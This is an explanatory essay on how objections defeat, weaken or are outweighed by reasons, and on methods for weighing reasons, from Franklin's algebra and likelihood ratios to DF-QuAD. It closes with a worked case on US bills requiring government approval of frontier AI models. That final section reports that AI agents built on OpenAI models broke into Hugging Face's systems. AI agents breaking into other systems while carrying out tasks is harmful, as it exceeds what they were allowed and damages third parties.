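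The effect of an objection also depends on which step of an argument it attacks. Battersby and Bailin, in *Guidelines for Reaching a Reasoned Judgment*, use "under cutter" more broadly, for any critique of an argument that supports one of the main claims in a debate. Their example is evidence that murder did not increase in places that abolished capital punishment. That evidence is a reason to deny that capital punishment deters murderers, so in Pollock's terms it rebuts the claim about deterrence. For someone deciding whether a country should have capital punishment, the same evidence removes a reason in favour but does not add a reason against. An objector who says only that "the deterrence argument fails" has not answered the other arguments for capital punishment.

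### Objections that weaken and objections that outweigh

Suppose the trial was sound, but the patient mentions she had a stomach ulcer some years ago. For people with that history, the risk of a serious bleed is four in 100, not two. The tablet would still prevent six strokes for every four bleeds it caused, so the doctor still recommends it, but with a credence of 0.7. The answer to question 5 is yes.

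In 1995 Pollock treated defeat as all or nothing, so an objection too weak to defeat a conclusion left it untouched. By 2001 he had decided that such an objection could still lower the support for the conclusion, and he called these objections diminishers. His main example compares two lotteries. In the smaller one, ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and nine other tickets share the rest equally. It seems safe to infer that ticket 1 will lose. In the larger one, there are 10,000 tickets and ticket 1 has the same chance as before, but each of the others is now also very unlikely to win. Pollock thinks this weakens the inference, because there is now a stronger case that each of the other tickets will lose, and if they all lost, ticket 1 would win.

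The example isn't very convincing, since ticket 1 has the same chance of losing in both lotteries. Anyone who measures support by probability, which Pollock refuses to do, will see no difference in support. A slightly altered version of another of his cases is better. Jones says it is raining and Smith, who is equally reliable, says it isn't, so a listener should believe neither. If Jones were very slightly more reliable, it would be absurd for the listener to be as sure of the rain as if Smith had said nothing.

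Some philosophers, including McGrath, use "defeat" to mean either reducing support or removing it, but it is clearer to say that the ulcer weakens the support for the advice.

Suppose, finally, that the patient had a serious bleed last month, which puts her risk of another at 15 in 100. That outweighs the six strokes in 100 that the tablet would prevent, so the doctor should withdraw the advice to take it. But the reason for that advice still holds, because the tablet prevents strokes as well as before. The patient still needs protection from strokes, so the doctor should look for another way to provide it.

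The risk of bleeding is a rebutting consideration by Pollock's definition, because at two, four or 15 in 100 it is a reason to deny that she ought to take the tablet. The size of the risk changes only how much that reason weighs. Outweighing is therefore a third relation, alongside rebutting and undercutting. It holds between two reasons that both still count, whereas undercutting leaves only one that does.

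### What an arguer takes on by conceding a point

On van Laar's account, when the doctor accepts that the ulcer is real and counts against the tablet, the doctor takes on two commitments. The doctor claims that the ulcer isn't enough to defeat the advice, and must defend that claim if the patient asks. The doctor also admits that the ulcer could defeat the advice in combination with other points. In van Laar's example of the expensive book, someone who says "it's expensive, but the story is exciting, so it's a good buy" implies that the price might have settled the matter if the story had been dull. Similarly, the doctor must allow that the ulcer, together with another medicine that makes bleeding more likely, might defeat the advice. The other person can therefore reasonably respond to a concession by looking for a further point that, combined with the conceded one, would defeat the conclusion.

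The person who objects has a lighter burden. A patient who asks "what about my ulcer?" can ask the doctor to show that the ulcer doesn't rule out the tablet, without first proving that it does. Once the doctor has shown this, she should accept the advice, question a different part of the case or raise a new objection. Van Laar also lets an arguer dismiss an objection as too far-fetched to need a proper answer, such as the objection that the pharmacist might have filled the bottle with the wrong pills. Someone who claims to have a strict proof can't reply this way, because even a far-fetched exception refutes a proof.

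Van Laar prefers not to talk of weighing, because it makes the comparison sound like a private perception that nobody else can question. He would replace the on-balance premise with a denial: it is not the case that, if the tablet can cause bleeding, the patient ought not to take it. The patient can challenge that denial. But it is true whether the risk is two in 100 or four, so it can't express the doctor's loss of confidence on hearing about the ulcer. Van Laar accepts that his version gives up the idea of a continuum of strengths. That is a serious loss, because many true objections only make a conclusion less certain.

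### What remains of an outweighed reason

The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave the best-known account of how a reason can be outweighed and still keep its force. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. The person ought to break it, but the promise still creates what Ross calls a prima facie duty, which would be the person's actual duty if nothing else of moral importance were at stake. Ross means a real feature of the situation, and he apologises for the phrase because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out to be an illusion. He compares it to gravity, where a body tends to move towards each of the bodies that attract it, but its actual path depends on all the forces together.

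The duty is evident in what people feel and do afterwards. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* Ross observes that people who rightly break a promise to relieve someone's distress feel compunction, though not shame or repentance. They also recognise a duty to make it up to the other person, perhaps by apologising and offering another lunch.

The compunction is weak evidence on its own, since people often feel bad about things that were never their responsibility. The duty to make amends is better evidence, because the friend could fairly complain if they never got an apology. Not every outweighed reason creates a debt to somebody. The parent owes nobody an apology for leaving the lawn uncut, but still has to cut it.

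In the medical case, the objection still matters after the doctor decides to prescribe the tablet. The ulcer is a reason to add a medicine that protects the stomach and to see the patient again in three months. If the patient bleeds anyway, the doctor has done nothing wrong, but should be sorry and get her treated quickly.

Ross also helps explain how strong an objection must be to defeat a conclusion. He thinks one should obviously keep a promise if breaking it would do only as much good as keeping it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains that he ranks the duty not to harm people above the duty to benefit them, so it takes a substantial benefit to justify a harm. A doctor who agrees might stop recommending the tablet well before it caused as many bleeds as it prevented strokes. The patient, who is choosing for herself, may see no such difference.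 Ross didn't think anyone could be certain in such cases, because we can come to think one duty more pressing but still take a moral risk whichever we choose.

### Reasons that are cancelled or excluded

Some reasons lose their force entirely, and philosophers call these reasons cancelled. *Kinds of Practical Reasons* (Piller 2006) gives the example of a promise to a robber not to call the police. The circumstances make the promise void, so the victim can call them without guilt and owes the robber nothing. Suppose the patient once made her doctor promise never to put her on a daily tablet, and now releases the doctor from the promise. The promise used to be a reason against the advice but no longer is, so an objection based on it fails at question 2.

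The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described another possibility, in which a reason keeps its force but a person should not act on it. He called a reason not to act on certain other reasons an exclusionary reason. *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought* (Kiesewetter, 2024) discusses Raz's example of Colin, who has promised his wife to consider only their son's interests in decisions about the boy's education. If Colin chooses a private school, he will have to keep his job and won't be able to write the book he longs to write. The book is still a reason against the private school, but because of his promise, Colin should not act on it.

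Heuer (2023) stresses in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* that the promise doesn't cancel the excluded reasons. In her version of the example, the best school is expensive and far away, and the parent who rightly chooses it still has to cope with the fees and the long journey. The parent would have been lucky if the cheap school nearby had been the best one, and calling this luck would make no sense if the fees had stopped mattering.

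Piller doubts that exclusion is different from outweighing. Another of Raz's examples is a soldier who obeys an order to take a tradesman's van without considering the case against it, but who would refuse an order to commit an atrocity. To know which orders to obey without question, the soldier must already have some idea of how strong the reasons against them are, and Piller thinks this requires weighing after all. On a common reading of Raz, Colin ought to choose the private school even if all his reasons together, including the book, favour the state school. Kiesewetter argues instead that people ought always to follow the balance of all their reasons. If they can do what an excluded reason favours without acting for that reason, there is no conflict. When they can't, Kiesewetter holds that the exclusionary reason is defeated.

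Even if Piller is right about the soldier, exclusion affects how one should answer an objection. Suppose a colleague points out that the clinic would earn more by giving a patient a different treatment. If the doctor replies that the patient's health outweighs the money, the colleague may reasonably ask how much money would be enough. The better reply is that a doctor should not consider the clinic's income when advising a patient. An excluded objection can pass the first two questions, since it is true and a reason of a sort, but it should not be weighed.

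### Two opposite mistakes

A true objection to an option is not enough to rule it out. The tablet can cause bleeding, but if people refuse it, six more in every 100 will have a stroke. If a true objection were enough, the patient could neither take the tablet nor refuse it, and she has to do one or the other. People who treat every true objection as decisive tend to go straight from "that's true" to "so I was wrong" without mentioning the reasons on the other side. They may look for drawbacks in only one of the options, or keep changing their mind to agree with whoever spoke last.

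The opposite mistake is an empty concession, which means conceding a point and letting it change nothing. The doctor calls the ulcer a very good point, then repeats the same advice with the same confidence and no extra precautions. *OSSA Day 3*, the Non Sequitur blog's notes on a conference talk by Govier, records her remark that openly considering opposing points often signals that the reasoner isn't rigid or dogmatic. Arguers have an incentive to make empty concessions because they can send that signal without reconsidering anything. This seems to have worked on most of Xie's students.

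To show that a concession isn't empty, the arguer must be able to say how the objection affected the conclusion's confidence, scope or remedy, and how much worse the objection would have to be to change the answer. An effect on one of the three may be enough. The ulcer lowered the doctor's confidence in the advice from 0.9 to 0.7, narrowed the advice to exclude patients who have had an ulcer and won't take a stomach medicine, and added that medicine as a remedy. The doctor can also say that the advice would change if the risk of bleeding rose above six in 100, because the tablet would then cause more bleeds than it prevented strokes. Such numbers are rarely available for contested questions, but a rough description will often do, such as "if she had bled in the past year".

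Battersby and Bailin mention a reply that fails this test. When told that capital punishment will inevitably kill some innocent people, a supporter answers that all socially useful practices have downsides that society must accept. The supporter could say the same whether one in 1,000 of those executed were innocent or one in three. Someone who would give this answer in either case has conceded that innocent people will die without letting that affect their view.

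An arguer can sincerely concede an objection without becoming less confident in the conclusion. They may have already taken the objection into account, in which case they should be able to say what effect it had. Or the objection may be too slight to make a noticeable difference. A tablet's bitter taste, for example, is a reason against taking it, but no doctor would be less confident in recommending the tablet because of it. The doctor can still say what would change the recommendation, such as a taste so unpleasant that the patient would start skipping doses.

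An arguer can also invent a threshold to sound reasonable, and others may not be able to tell until new evidence arrives. If the doctor says a risk of six in 100 would change the advice, and a later study puts this patient's risk at eight, the doctor should change the advice or point to something else that has changed, such as a larger benefit. If the doctor just raises the limit to ten, the doctor was never going to change the advice at six.

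## How to weigh reasons and combine them

The doctor could compare bleeds with strokes because a trial had counted both and the patient considered them about equally bad. People who weigh reasons on a contested question rarely have either advantage. They have to judge how much each reason counts and then what the reasons support when taken together.

### Where weights come from

Wellman wrote that we weigh reasons by "repeated thinking through", a phrase that Fischer (2011), in *Issues in conductive argument weight*, calls not very helpful. Wellman's comparison with judging two piles of stones by hefting them is better. He rejected the image of a balance with the pros in one pan and the cons in the other, because it suggests that everyone would read off the same result. As Yu and Zenker report, he added that a person can heft only small piles in one go. With bigger piles, the person has to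 lift the stones one by one and estimate the total. Similarly, nobody can keep more than a few reasons in mind at once.

Hefting reasons, or judging their weight by feel, gives someone who disagrees nothing to examine. Govier tried to fix this by looking at the generalisation behind each reason. Each reason in her euthanasia argument relies on one that holds other things being equal, such as "if a practice would cut social costs, it should be legal". She calls a reason strong if its generalisation has few exceptions and weak if it has many. By this test, cutting social costs is a weak reason, because few people would support abolishing schools for the blind or ending pensions for people over 80, though both would cut social costs.

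The philosopher Harald Wohlrapp objects that nobody can count exceptions, since a general principle can have as many as one likes. Thomas Fischer replies, in *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments*, that one need only judge how common the exceptional cases are, which people learn roughly by living in a society. They know that their society often accepts costs for other aims and seldom lets people suffer unbearable pain to save money. The philosopher Robert Pinto raises a more serious objection. To recognise the schools as an exception, one must already have judged that the pupils matter more than the money, so weights can't originally come from counting exceptions. Counting can still help someone get from a judgement they are sure of to one they are unsure of.

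Fischer proposes putting each reason into one of a few categories, from "very strong" to "very weak", and arguing for the category if anyone disputes it. Suppose somebody calls the saving in social costs a strong reason to legalise euthanasia. A critic can ask why saving money should count for more here than it does with schools and pensions. The other person might answer that the patients have chosen to die, whereas the pupils never chose to lose their schools. That difference is real, but it seems only to remove an objection to saving the money, without making the money matter more, so the critic has a good case for calling the reason "weak".

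Courts argue from earlier cases in a similar way. Fischer describes work by the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon on three lawsuits about interrupted hunts. In the first, a man was chasing a fox over open land when someone else killed it and carried it off. The hunter lost because he had never possessed the fox. In the second, a man made his living by luring wild ducks to his pond, and the defendant maliciously scared them away with guns. The pond owner won, although he had never possessed the ducks. In the third, a commercial fisherman was closing his nets when a rival sped into the gap and caught the fish.

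The duck case can be read as showing that earning a living outweighs not having possession. That helps the first fisherman, but his rival was earning a living too, so the rival has two reasons on his side against one, and he did win. But perhaps the pond owner won because he owned the pond, in which case the duck case doesn't support a fisherman at sea. Earlier decisions limit the weights that someone can consistently defend, but several sets of weights may fit those decisions.

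Yu and Zenker trace the weights of reasons to values. Most parents rank a child's education above a neat lawn, and on this account that ranking is why the film outweighs the mowing. The speaker can leave the ranking implicit in the claim that the conclusion follows from the reasons, but should say which reason is more important if someone challenges the argument.

A ranking of values can't settle the weights alone, though. A child matters more than a lawn, but a parent could sensibly skip watching a dull cartoon with the child to mow a lawn that would take twice as long next week. For Pinto, weight depends both on how important a feature is and on how much of it is present. Pay rises of £200 and £20,000 appeal to the same value, but only the larger is much of a reason to change jobs. To compare the importance of two features, Pinto asks whether we would prefer a situation with only the first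 or one with only the second, and whether we would prefer it "just a bit" or "to a great extent".

### Whether weights are subjective

Wohlrapp thinks weights are only individual preferences, even when the individual is a judge whose preferences have legal force. If he is right, two people who agree on all the reasons for and against euthanasia but weigh them differently have nothing left to discuss.

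Fischer's reply develops Wellman's comparison with an example in which about 40 people lift the same objects and sort them from heavy to light. Frail people find most of the objects heavy and weightlifters find most of them light, but the group soon learns to allow for this and treats people of average strength as the standard. We similarly define colours by how things look in normal daylight, so nobody thinks a red coat turns black at night. Judgements of weight can therefore be rough and personal without being matters of taste, as a preference for chocolate over vanilla is. Fischer (2012), in *Current Issues in Conductive Argument Weight*, adds that deep disagreements about values don't show that weights are subjective.

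This is a good answer to the claim that rough judgements must be arbitrary, but it doesn't show that an agreed weight is correct. When 40 people agree that a stone is heavy, its mass explains their agreement, and a scale can confirm their judgement, but there is no such scale for reasons. Forty slave owners might have agreed that the interests of slaves weighed very little. Yu and Zenker accept that nobody has established an objective ranking of values. Like Wellman, they rely instead on what would persuade people who think in the normal way, after unlimited criticism. That test would have exposed the slave owners' mistake only if the critics had included slaves or people who took the slaves' side.

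Still, people can criticise a weight in ways they can't criticise a taste for vanilla. Someone may have given the same fact different weights in two similar cases, misjudged how large a benefit would be, or forgotten who would be worse off. Two people might avoid all such mistakes and still disagree about euthanasia. It is then more honest for each to say which value they put first than to claim that the reasons settle the matter.

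### Striking out reasons of equal weight

The best-known method of combining reasons comes from Benjamin Franklin's 1772 letter to the English chemist Joseph Priestley, who had asked for advice on an important decision. Franklin said he didn't know enough to tell Priestley what to decide, but could tell him how to decide. He thought such decisions were hard mainly because people don't think of all the reasons at once, so they lean one way and then the other depending on which reasons they have in mind.

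To make a difficult decision, Franklin divided a sheet of paper into two columns, for and against, and noted reasons over three or four days as they occurred to him. He then estimated their weights. Where a reason on one side seemed equal to a reason on the other, he struck out both, and where one seemed equal to two on the other, he struck out all three. The remaining reasons showed him which side weighed more. If nothing important occurred to him in another day or two, he decided for that side. He called the method moral or prudential algebra, though he didn't think anyone could measure reasons as precisely as algebraic quantities.

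Crossing out equally strong reasons on opposite sides can settle a question without any numbers. Suppose there are three strong reasons and one weak reason for a plan, and two strong reasons and one medium reason against it. Crossing out two strong reasons on each side leaves a strong and a weak reason for the plan and a medium one against it. The reasons for the plan outweigh the reasons against it whatever numbers we use, as long as weights can be added together and a strong reason gets a higher number than a medium one.

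In other lists, the reasons don't cancel so neatly. Fischer considers an argument with four strong reasons for its conclusion, and five moderate and five weak reasons against. If strong, moderate and weak reasons score 3, 2 and 1, the conclusion loses by 15 to 12. If they score 10, 5 and 2, it wins by 40 to 35. (Fischer swaps these two verdicts, but the example still works.) The words "strong", "moderate" and "weak" fit both sets of numbers equally well. The sensible response is to say that the categories don't settle the question and to look at the reasons again. Perhaps two of the weak ones are the same reason, or one of the moderate ones belongs in a different category. Fischer suspects that some arguments, such as one with a single strong reason for its conclusion and nine weak ones against, have no rational verdict as they stand.

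A struck-out reason should stay legible. If a reason in favour turns out to be false, the reason against that it cancelled counts again.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

When the question is whether something is true, weight can have an exact meaning. Suppose a woman thinks the factory where she works is as likely as not to close within a year, so her odds are 1 to 1. The local newspaper then reports that it will close. She thinks the paper would run such a story about 40 per cent of the time if the factory were going to close, and about 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. Dividing 40 by 10 gives a likelihood ratio of 4.

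A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The evidence is a reason to believe the claim if the ratio is above 1, a reason against it if the ratio is below 1, and irrelevant if the ratio is exactly 1.

The local radio station also reports the closure, which she gives a ratio of 2. Against this, the company is advertising for permanent staff. She thinks it a third as likely to do that if it is about to close, so the ratio is 1/3. To combine the evidence, she multiplies:

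new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence

Her credence is then the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| Evidence counted so far | Odds of closure | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 |
| Newspaper | 4 | 0.80 |
| Newspaper and radio | 8 | 0.89 |
| Newspaper, radio and job advertisement | 8/3 | 0.73 |

The advertisement is a true and relevant objection that lowers her credence from 0.89 to 0.73, but she should still expect the factory to close.

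The same objection lowers people's credence by different amounts, depending on how confident they were before. An objection with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 lowers a credence of 0.5 to 0.25, but a credence of 0.99 only to 0.97. Someone who was already nearly certain may therefore give an objection its full weight and hardly change their mind.

Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so here reasons add up like weights on a scale. In logarithms to base 2, the newspaper counts for 2 units, the radio for 1 and the advertisement for about −1.6. The total is about 1.4 units in favour of closure, or odds of 8 to 3, as before.

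Yu and Zenker warn that such calculations are objective only when we can assume frequencies of repeated events. For a single event like this closure, the starting odds and the ratios are personal estimates, since the woman has not watched a hundred similar factories. But the calculation divides one vague judgement into parts that others can dispute. For example, a colleague might tell her that head office places the same advertisement every spring, whatever its plans. This would undercut the objection by bringing its ratio close to 1, so her credence should return most of the way to 0.89.

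### A scoring rule for structured debates

In a debate, people also reply to each other's reasons, and reply to the replies. Quantitative bipolar argumentation is a way to score such debates, called "bipolar" because one argument can either support or attack another. Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1 for its strength by itself, and a rule then calculates its final strength from the arguments that support and attack it. *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) introduced one such rule, DF-QuAD, to help people choose between options.

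The calculation begins with the arguments that nobody has replied to and works back to the options. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, restate the formulas, which amount to this:

1. Combine the strengths of the supporting arguments. Two strengths *a* and *b* make *a* + *b* − *ab*, and any further ones join in the same way. Call the result *S*.
2. Combine the attacking arguments in the same way and call the result *A*. With no arguments on a side, its total is 0.
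3. If *S* is larger, the final strength is base + (1 − base) × (*S* − *A*).
4. Otherwise, the final strength is base − base × (*A* − *S*).

In an engineering example from Rago and colleagues, a designer has to decide whether a building management system or the users should control a room's ventilation. One argument for the central system is that it saves energy, and another is that elderly occupants need simpler settings. There are three replies to the second argument: user controls are fairly simple, elderly people who have difficulty will probably have carers, and the building is meant for young professionals. User control would make people more satisfied, but careless users could cause losses. Every option and argument has a base score of 0.5.

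The three replies combine to 0.875, which reduces the argument about elderly occupants from 0.5 to 0.0625. Together with the 0.5 for saving energy, that gives the central system support of about 0.53 and a final strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.53, or about 0.77. The arguments for and against user control are equally strong, so it stays at 0.5. The central system therefore scores higher, almost entirely because it saves energy.

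DF-QuAD replaced an earlier rule whose result could change abruptly. Rago and colleagues show this in a version of the example with different base scores (0.5 for user control, 0.9 for user satisfaction and 0.2 for carelessness). User control has a strength of 0.95 before anyone mentions careless users. That objection lowers it to 0.675 under the earlier rule, but only to 0.85 under DF-QuAD. The earlier rule switched to a different formula as soon as an option had arguments on both sides, so even a very weak objection could remove much of the option's strength. Its inventors thought this might suit some purposes, and Rago and colleagues agree that either rule can be useful, depending on the setting.

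A DF-QuAD strength is not a credence, though it can look like one. User control scored 0.5 with one argument on each side, and would have scored the same with no arguments. The rule also lets weak arguments accumulate quickly. Ten supporting arguments with a strength of 0.2 each combine to 0.89, nearly as much as a single argument with a strength of 0.9.

Researchers now apply the rule to arguments written by language models. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) notes that DF-QuAD always returns the same strengths for the same arguments and base scores. Anyone can therefore check the arithmetic, but the result can still be wrong if the base scores are wrong. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) keeps an argument's base score separate from its strength after the debate, so a reader who distrusts a result can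 ask which one is wrong.

### Counting the same reason twice

Suppose the radio station simply repeated the newspaper's story. Once the paper had printed it, the station would have broadcast it whether or not the factory was closing, so the broadcast has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds are then 4 × 1 × 1/3, or 4 to 3, and the woman's credence should be 0.57 instead of 0.73.

She can avoid the mistake by asking how much more likely each new piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, given the evidence she has already counted. The answer may lie between the extremes. If a radio journalist made one quick call to the company before repeating the story, the broadcast might have a ratio of 1.3, and her credence should be 0.63.

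Pollock denied that separate arguments for a conclusion add up. Fischer isn't convinced, since people treat reasons as adding up all the time and seem entitled to. The factory example supports Fischer, though the less independent a second report is of the first, the less it adds.

Reasons for an action need a different test, because a common source makes evidence redundant but not benefits. In Govier's euthanasia argument, a patient's pain and the relatives' agony at watching it have the same cause, but they are harms to different people, so both count. However, "it would save patients from pain" and "it would reduce patients' suffering" are mostly the same benefit in different words, and listing both would exaggerate the case.

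DF-QuAD can't detect when two arguments are the same one reworded. An argument with a strength of 0.5 gives 0.5 support, but the same argument in two wordings gives 0.75. The risk of double counting is greater when one writer produces all the arguments. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes a system in which one language model writes an argument from the point of view of each speaker in a debate. The model could add the same idea of its own to several of these arguments, even if the speakers had different reasons, and DF-QuAD would count it each time.

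It is easy to make the same error with Yu and Zenker's variation on the film example. Its premises are that the film is ideal for underage viewers and that your son is underage. Neither premise alone is a reason to go to the film, so anyone scoring the argument should give the pair one weight.

### Reasons that change with the context

Adding also assumes that a reason keeps its weight when other facts change. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies this. His view, called holism about reasons, is that a fact that favours something in one case may favour it less in another, not favour it at all, or even count against it. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue, and so counts against its being red.

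This is also true of practical reasons. The fact that a joke would embarrass someone is usually a reason not to tell it, but it may be the reason to tell it at a party where the guests have come to mock each other. In Pinto's example, someone likes chocolate ice cream and likes vanilla but doesn't want both in one bowl. The appeal of each flavour depends on whether the other is there, so adding their separate scores would give the wrong answer.

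An opponent of holism can reply that we have described the reason too briefly. "It looks red to someone whose eyesight is normal and who has taken no such drug" might count in the same direction everywhere. But people have to keep adding to the description as they think of new exceptions, as with the list of circumstances in which promises bind. Even if a complete description exists, people weighing reasons don't have it, so they have to check whether a weight from an earlier case still applies.

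A fact can appear on both sides without changing direction. A house's remote position may be a reason to buy it, because it is quiet, and a reason not to, because the nearest doctor is an hour away. Fischer suggests that one feature bears on more than one value here. The buyer can then list the quiet and the distance separately and weigh both.

### Reasons that justify without requiring

Suppose a woman could give a kidney to a stranger who would otherwise die. Saving a life is a good enough reason to accept an operation and weeks of recovery, so donating would not be foolish. Yet most people think she may also refuse. This is puzzling if each reason has a single weight, because then either saving the stranger outweighs the burden of the operation and recovery, and she ought to donate, or it doesn't, and donating is a mistake.

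If the two sides were exactly equal, any small addition should settle the matter. She would then have to donate if she learned that the stranger would live a year longer than the doctors had first thought, and hardly anyone thinks that. Some philosophers, notably Joshua Gert, conclude that a reason has two kinds of strength, one for justifying an act that would otherwise be unreasonable and one for making it unreasonable not to act. A reason can have a lot of the first and much less of the second. Others would say that she is required to donate and that most of us are too easy on ourselves.

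Yu and Zenker propose a general rule that we should act on whichever conclusion has more support, and say that nobody can criticise it on rational grounds. The kidney case is a reason to doubt that. Even if there is more to be said for donating than against it, we need to ask whether the reasons require donating or only justify it before concluding "you ought to donate". If they only justify it, the right conclusion is "you may donate".

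### Evidence for a belief and reasons for an action

Pinto uses a case from Steve Patterson to show that the force of a reason can depend on the risk of relying on it. A snake bites a child, and the parents are fairly sure that the snake was harmless. The evidence supports believing that the child is in no danger, but the parents should still leave for the hospital at once, because an untreated bite could kill the child if they are wrong.

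The parents might make one of two mistakes. They might stay at home because the snake was probably harmless, as if the more probable belief settled what to do. Or they might conclude that the snake was probably venomous, treating the possible death as evidence about the snake when it is only a reason to go to the hospital.

Pinto treats risk as separate from weight. Fischer doubts this, because the possible death already looks like a consideration. It seems simpler to count the possible death as a reason for going and let its weight depend on how likely it is and how bad it would be. That also avoids counting the danger twice, as a reason and as a risk.

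Waiting for more evidence is a choice too, and for the child it could be the worst one. People choosing what to do must also consider what they could lose. Suppose the factory worker is thinking of selling her house. Selling now would save her £10,000 if the factory closes and cost her £20,000 if it doesn't. Selling is worthwhile only if her credence that it will close is above two-thirds, so she should sell at 0.73 but not at 0.57. Looking for another job takes only a few evenings, so she should do that at either figure.

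### When to use a ranking or a sensitivity check

The worker now knows that the doubt that matters is whether the radio station copied the newspaper. She should find out before selling the house, but she doesn't need to before updating her CV. She has done a sensitivity check, which means changing an uncertain figure within reasonable limits to see whether the conclusion changes too.

A reasoner can also check how far an estimate would have to change to alter the answer. If the two reports are independent, her credence would fall to 0.5 only if the job advertisement were eight times as likely from a factory that was staying open as from one that was closing. She assumed it was three times as likely. A critic could reasonably argue for four or five, but she should still expect the factory to close.

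Rago and colleagues do the same with the ventilation example. When the central system scores 0.925, user control ties with it only if the argument about careless users has a base score of 0.05. Anyone who gives that argument a higher score should choose the central system, so the designers needn't argue about whether it deserves 0.2 or 0.6. They do need to watch for someone choosing scores to get the answer they want. Rago and colleagues warn that the feature is undesirable where manipulation could be a problem.

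A ranking is better when the reasons have no common unit but most of them cancel, as in Franklin's method. The ranking needn't be complete. *An Attempt at Unifying Natural Language Argument Structures* assumes only a partial order of importance, in which some reasons may not be ranked against each other. For example, someone can be sure that relieving unbearable pain matters more than saving public money without knowing how personal choice ranks against either.

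Numbers are more useful when people can test them. Fischer describes Alison Chorley's doctoral work on trade secret lawsuits. Chorley ranked the values at stake, gave each a number and divided it among the facts that bore on that value. Revealing a secret in a public forum, for instance, counted against a company with a weight of −0.27, compared with −0.06 for telling a few outsiders. The starting numbers were partly arbitrary, but Chorley could test different schemes by how well they predicted the results of other past cases. The best scheme weighted facts by how strongly each supported its value. Fischer cautions that the experiments were limited and covered one area of law.

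Weights for the reasons about voluntary euthanasia can't be tested in that way, because nobody has a set of correct verdicts to test them against. If someone scores the relief of pain at 8 and the danger of abuse at 6, a critic can't tell whether they assumed one case of abuse a year or a thousand. They would tell the critic more by saying, "I would support the law if it led to abuse in one case in 10,000, but not if it did in one in 50." They may be unsure about the rates in between, and can say so. The critic then knows to look for evidence of how often such a law leads to abuse.

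Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to look for one decision method that is best everywhere, and that people should compare methods partly by what each one assumes. Franklin's method assumes that the reasons are separate and that their weights don't depend on each other. Multiplying likelihood ratios requires a claim that is either true or false, and a ratio for each piece of evidence that takes the other evidence into account. DF-QuAD needs base scores that somebody can defend. If a method's assumptions don't hold, its precise answer may be worse than a rough judgement, because people are less likely to question a precise answer.

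## A worked case on government approval of AI models before release

Members of the US Congress disagree about whether the law should require government approval before a company releases an advanced AI model, and so do the people who build the models. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether officials could recognise a dangerous model, and partly about values, such as how long it is worth waiting for a safer one.

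### The bills and their status

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 (news release, Targeted News Service). The bill covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which a company needs approval before it can release such a model. Under the bill, independent organisations do the checking, not government staff.

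Two rival proposals differ in who has to act. Under Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a company would not need permission to release a model. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that in the bill's July version, licensed private verifiers would assess the largest developers, and the Commerce Department would intervene only over an imminent catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release or internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

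None of these is law. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so Schiff would have to introduce the MONITOR Act again. Democrats will then control both chambers, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, and President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need Republican votes.

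The Trump administration has meanwhile been approving models informally, as the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. By 8 July the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

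"Government approval" could therefore mean several things, and people who don't say which one they mean may argue about different laws. Here is one precise version:

> A federal agency must approve a frontier model before a company releases it to the American public. The agency has 60 days to decide, and must refuse if it finds that the model is likely to cause serious harm to people outside the company.

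The 60 days come from a different bill, Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, the bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension.

The answer also depends on what would happen without the law. Companies might publish safety reports and hire auditors but decide for themselves when to release a model. If the informal approvals continued instead, much of the delay would happen with or without the law, so delay would be a weaker reason against it.

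### The reasons for approval

The main reason for requiring approval is that a faulty model can hurt people who had no say in its release. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies' systems.

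Schiff adds that companies cannot fix this alone. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes the senator as blaming the profit motive and "a collective action problem". A company that spends another month on checks may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer to go slower. A legal requirement would make every company it covers wait.

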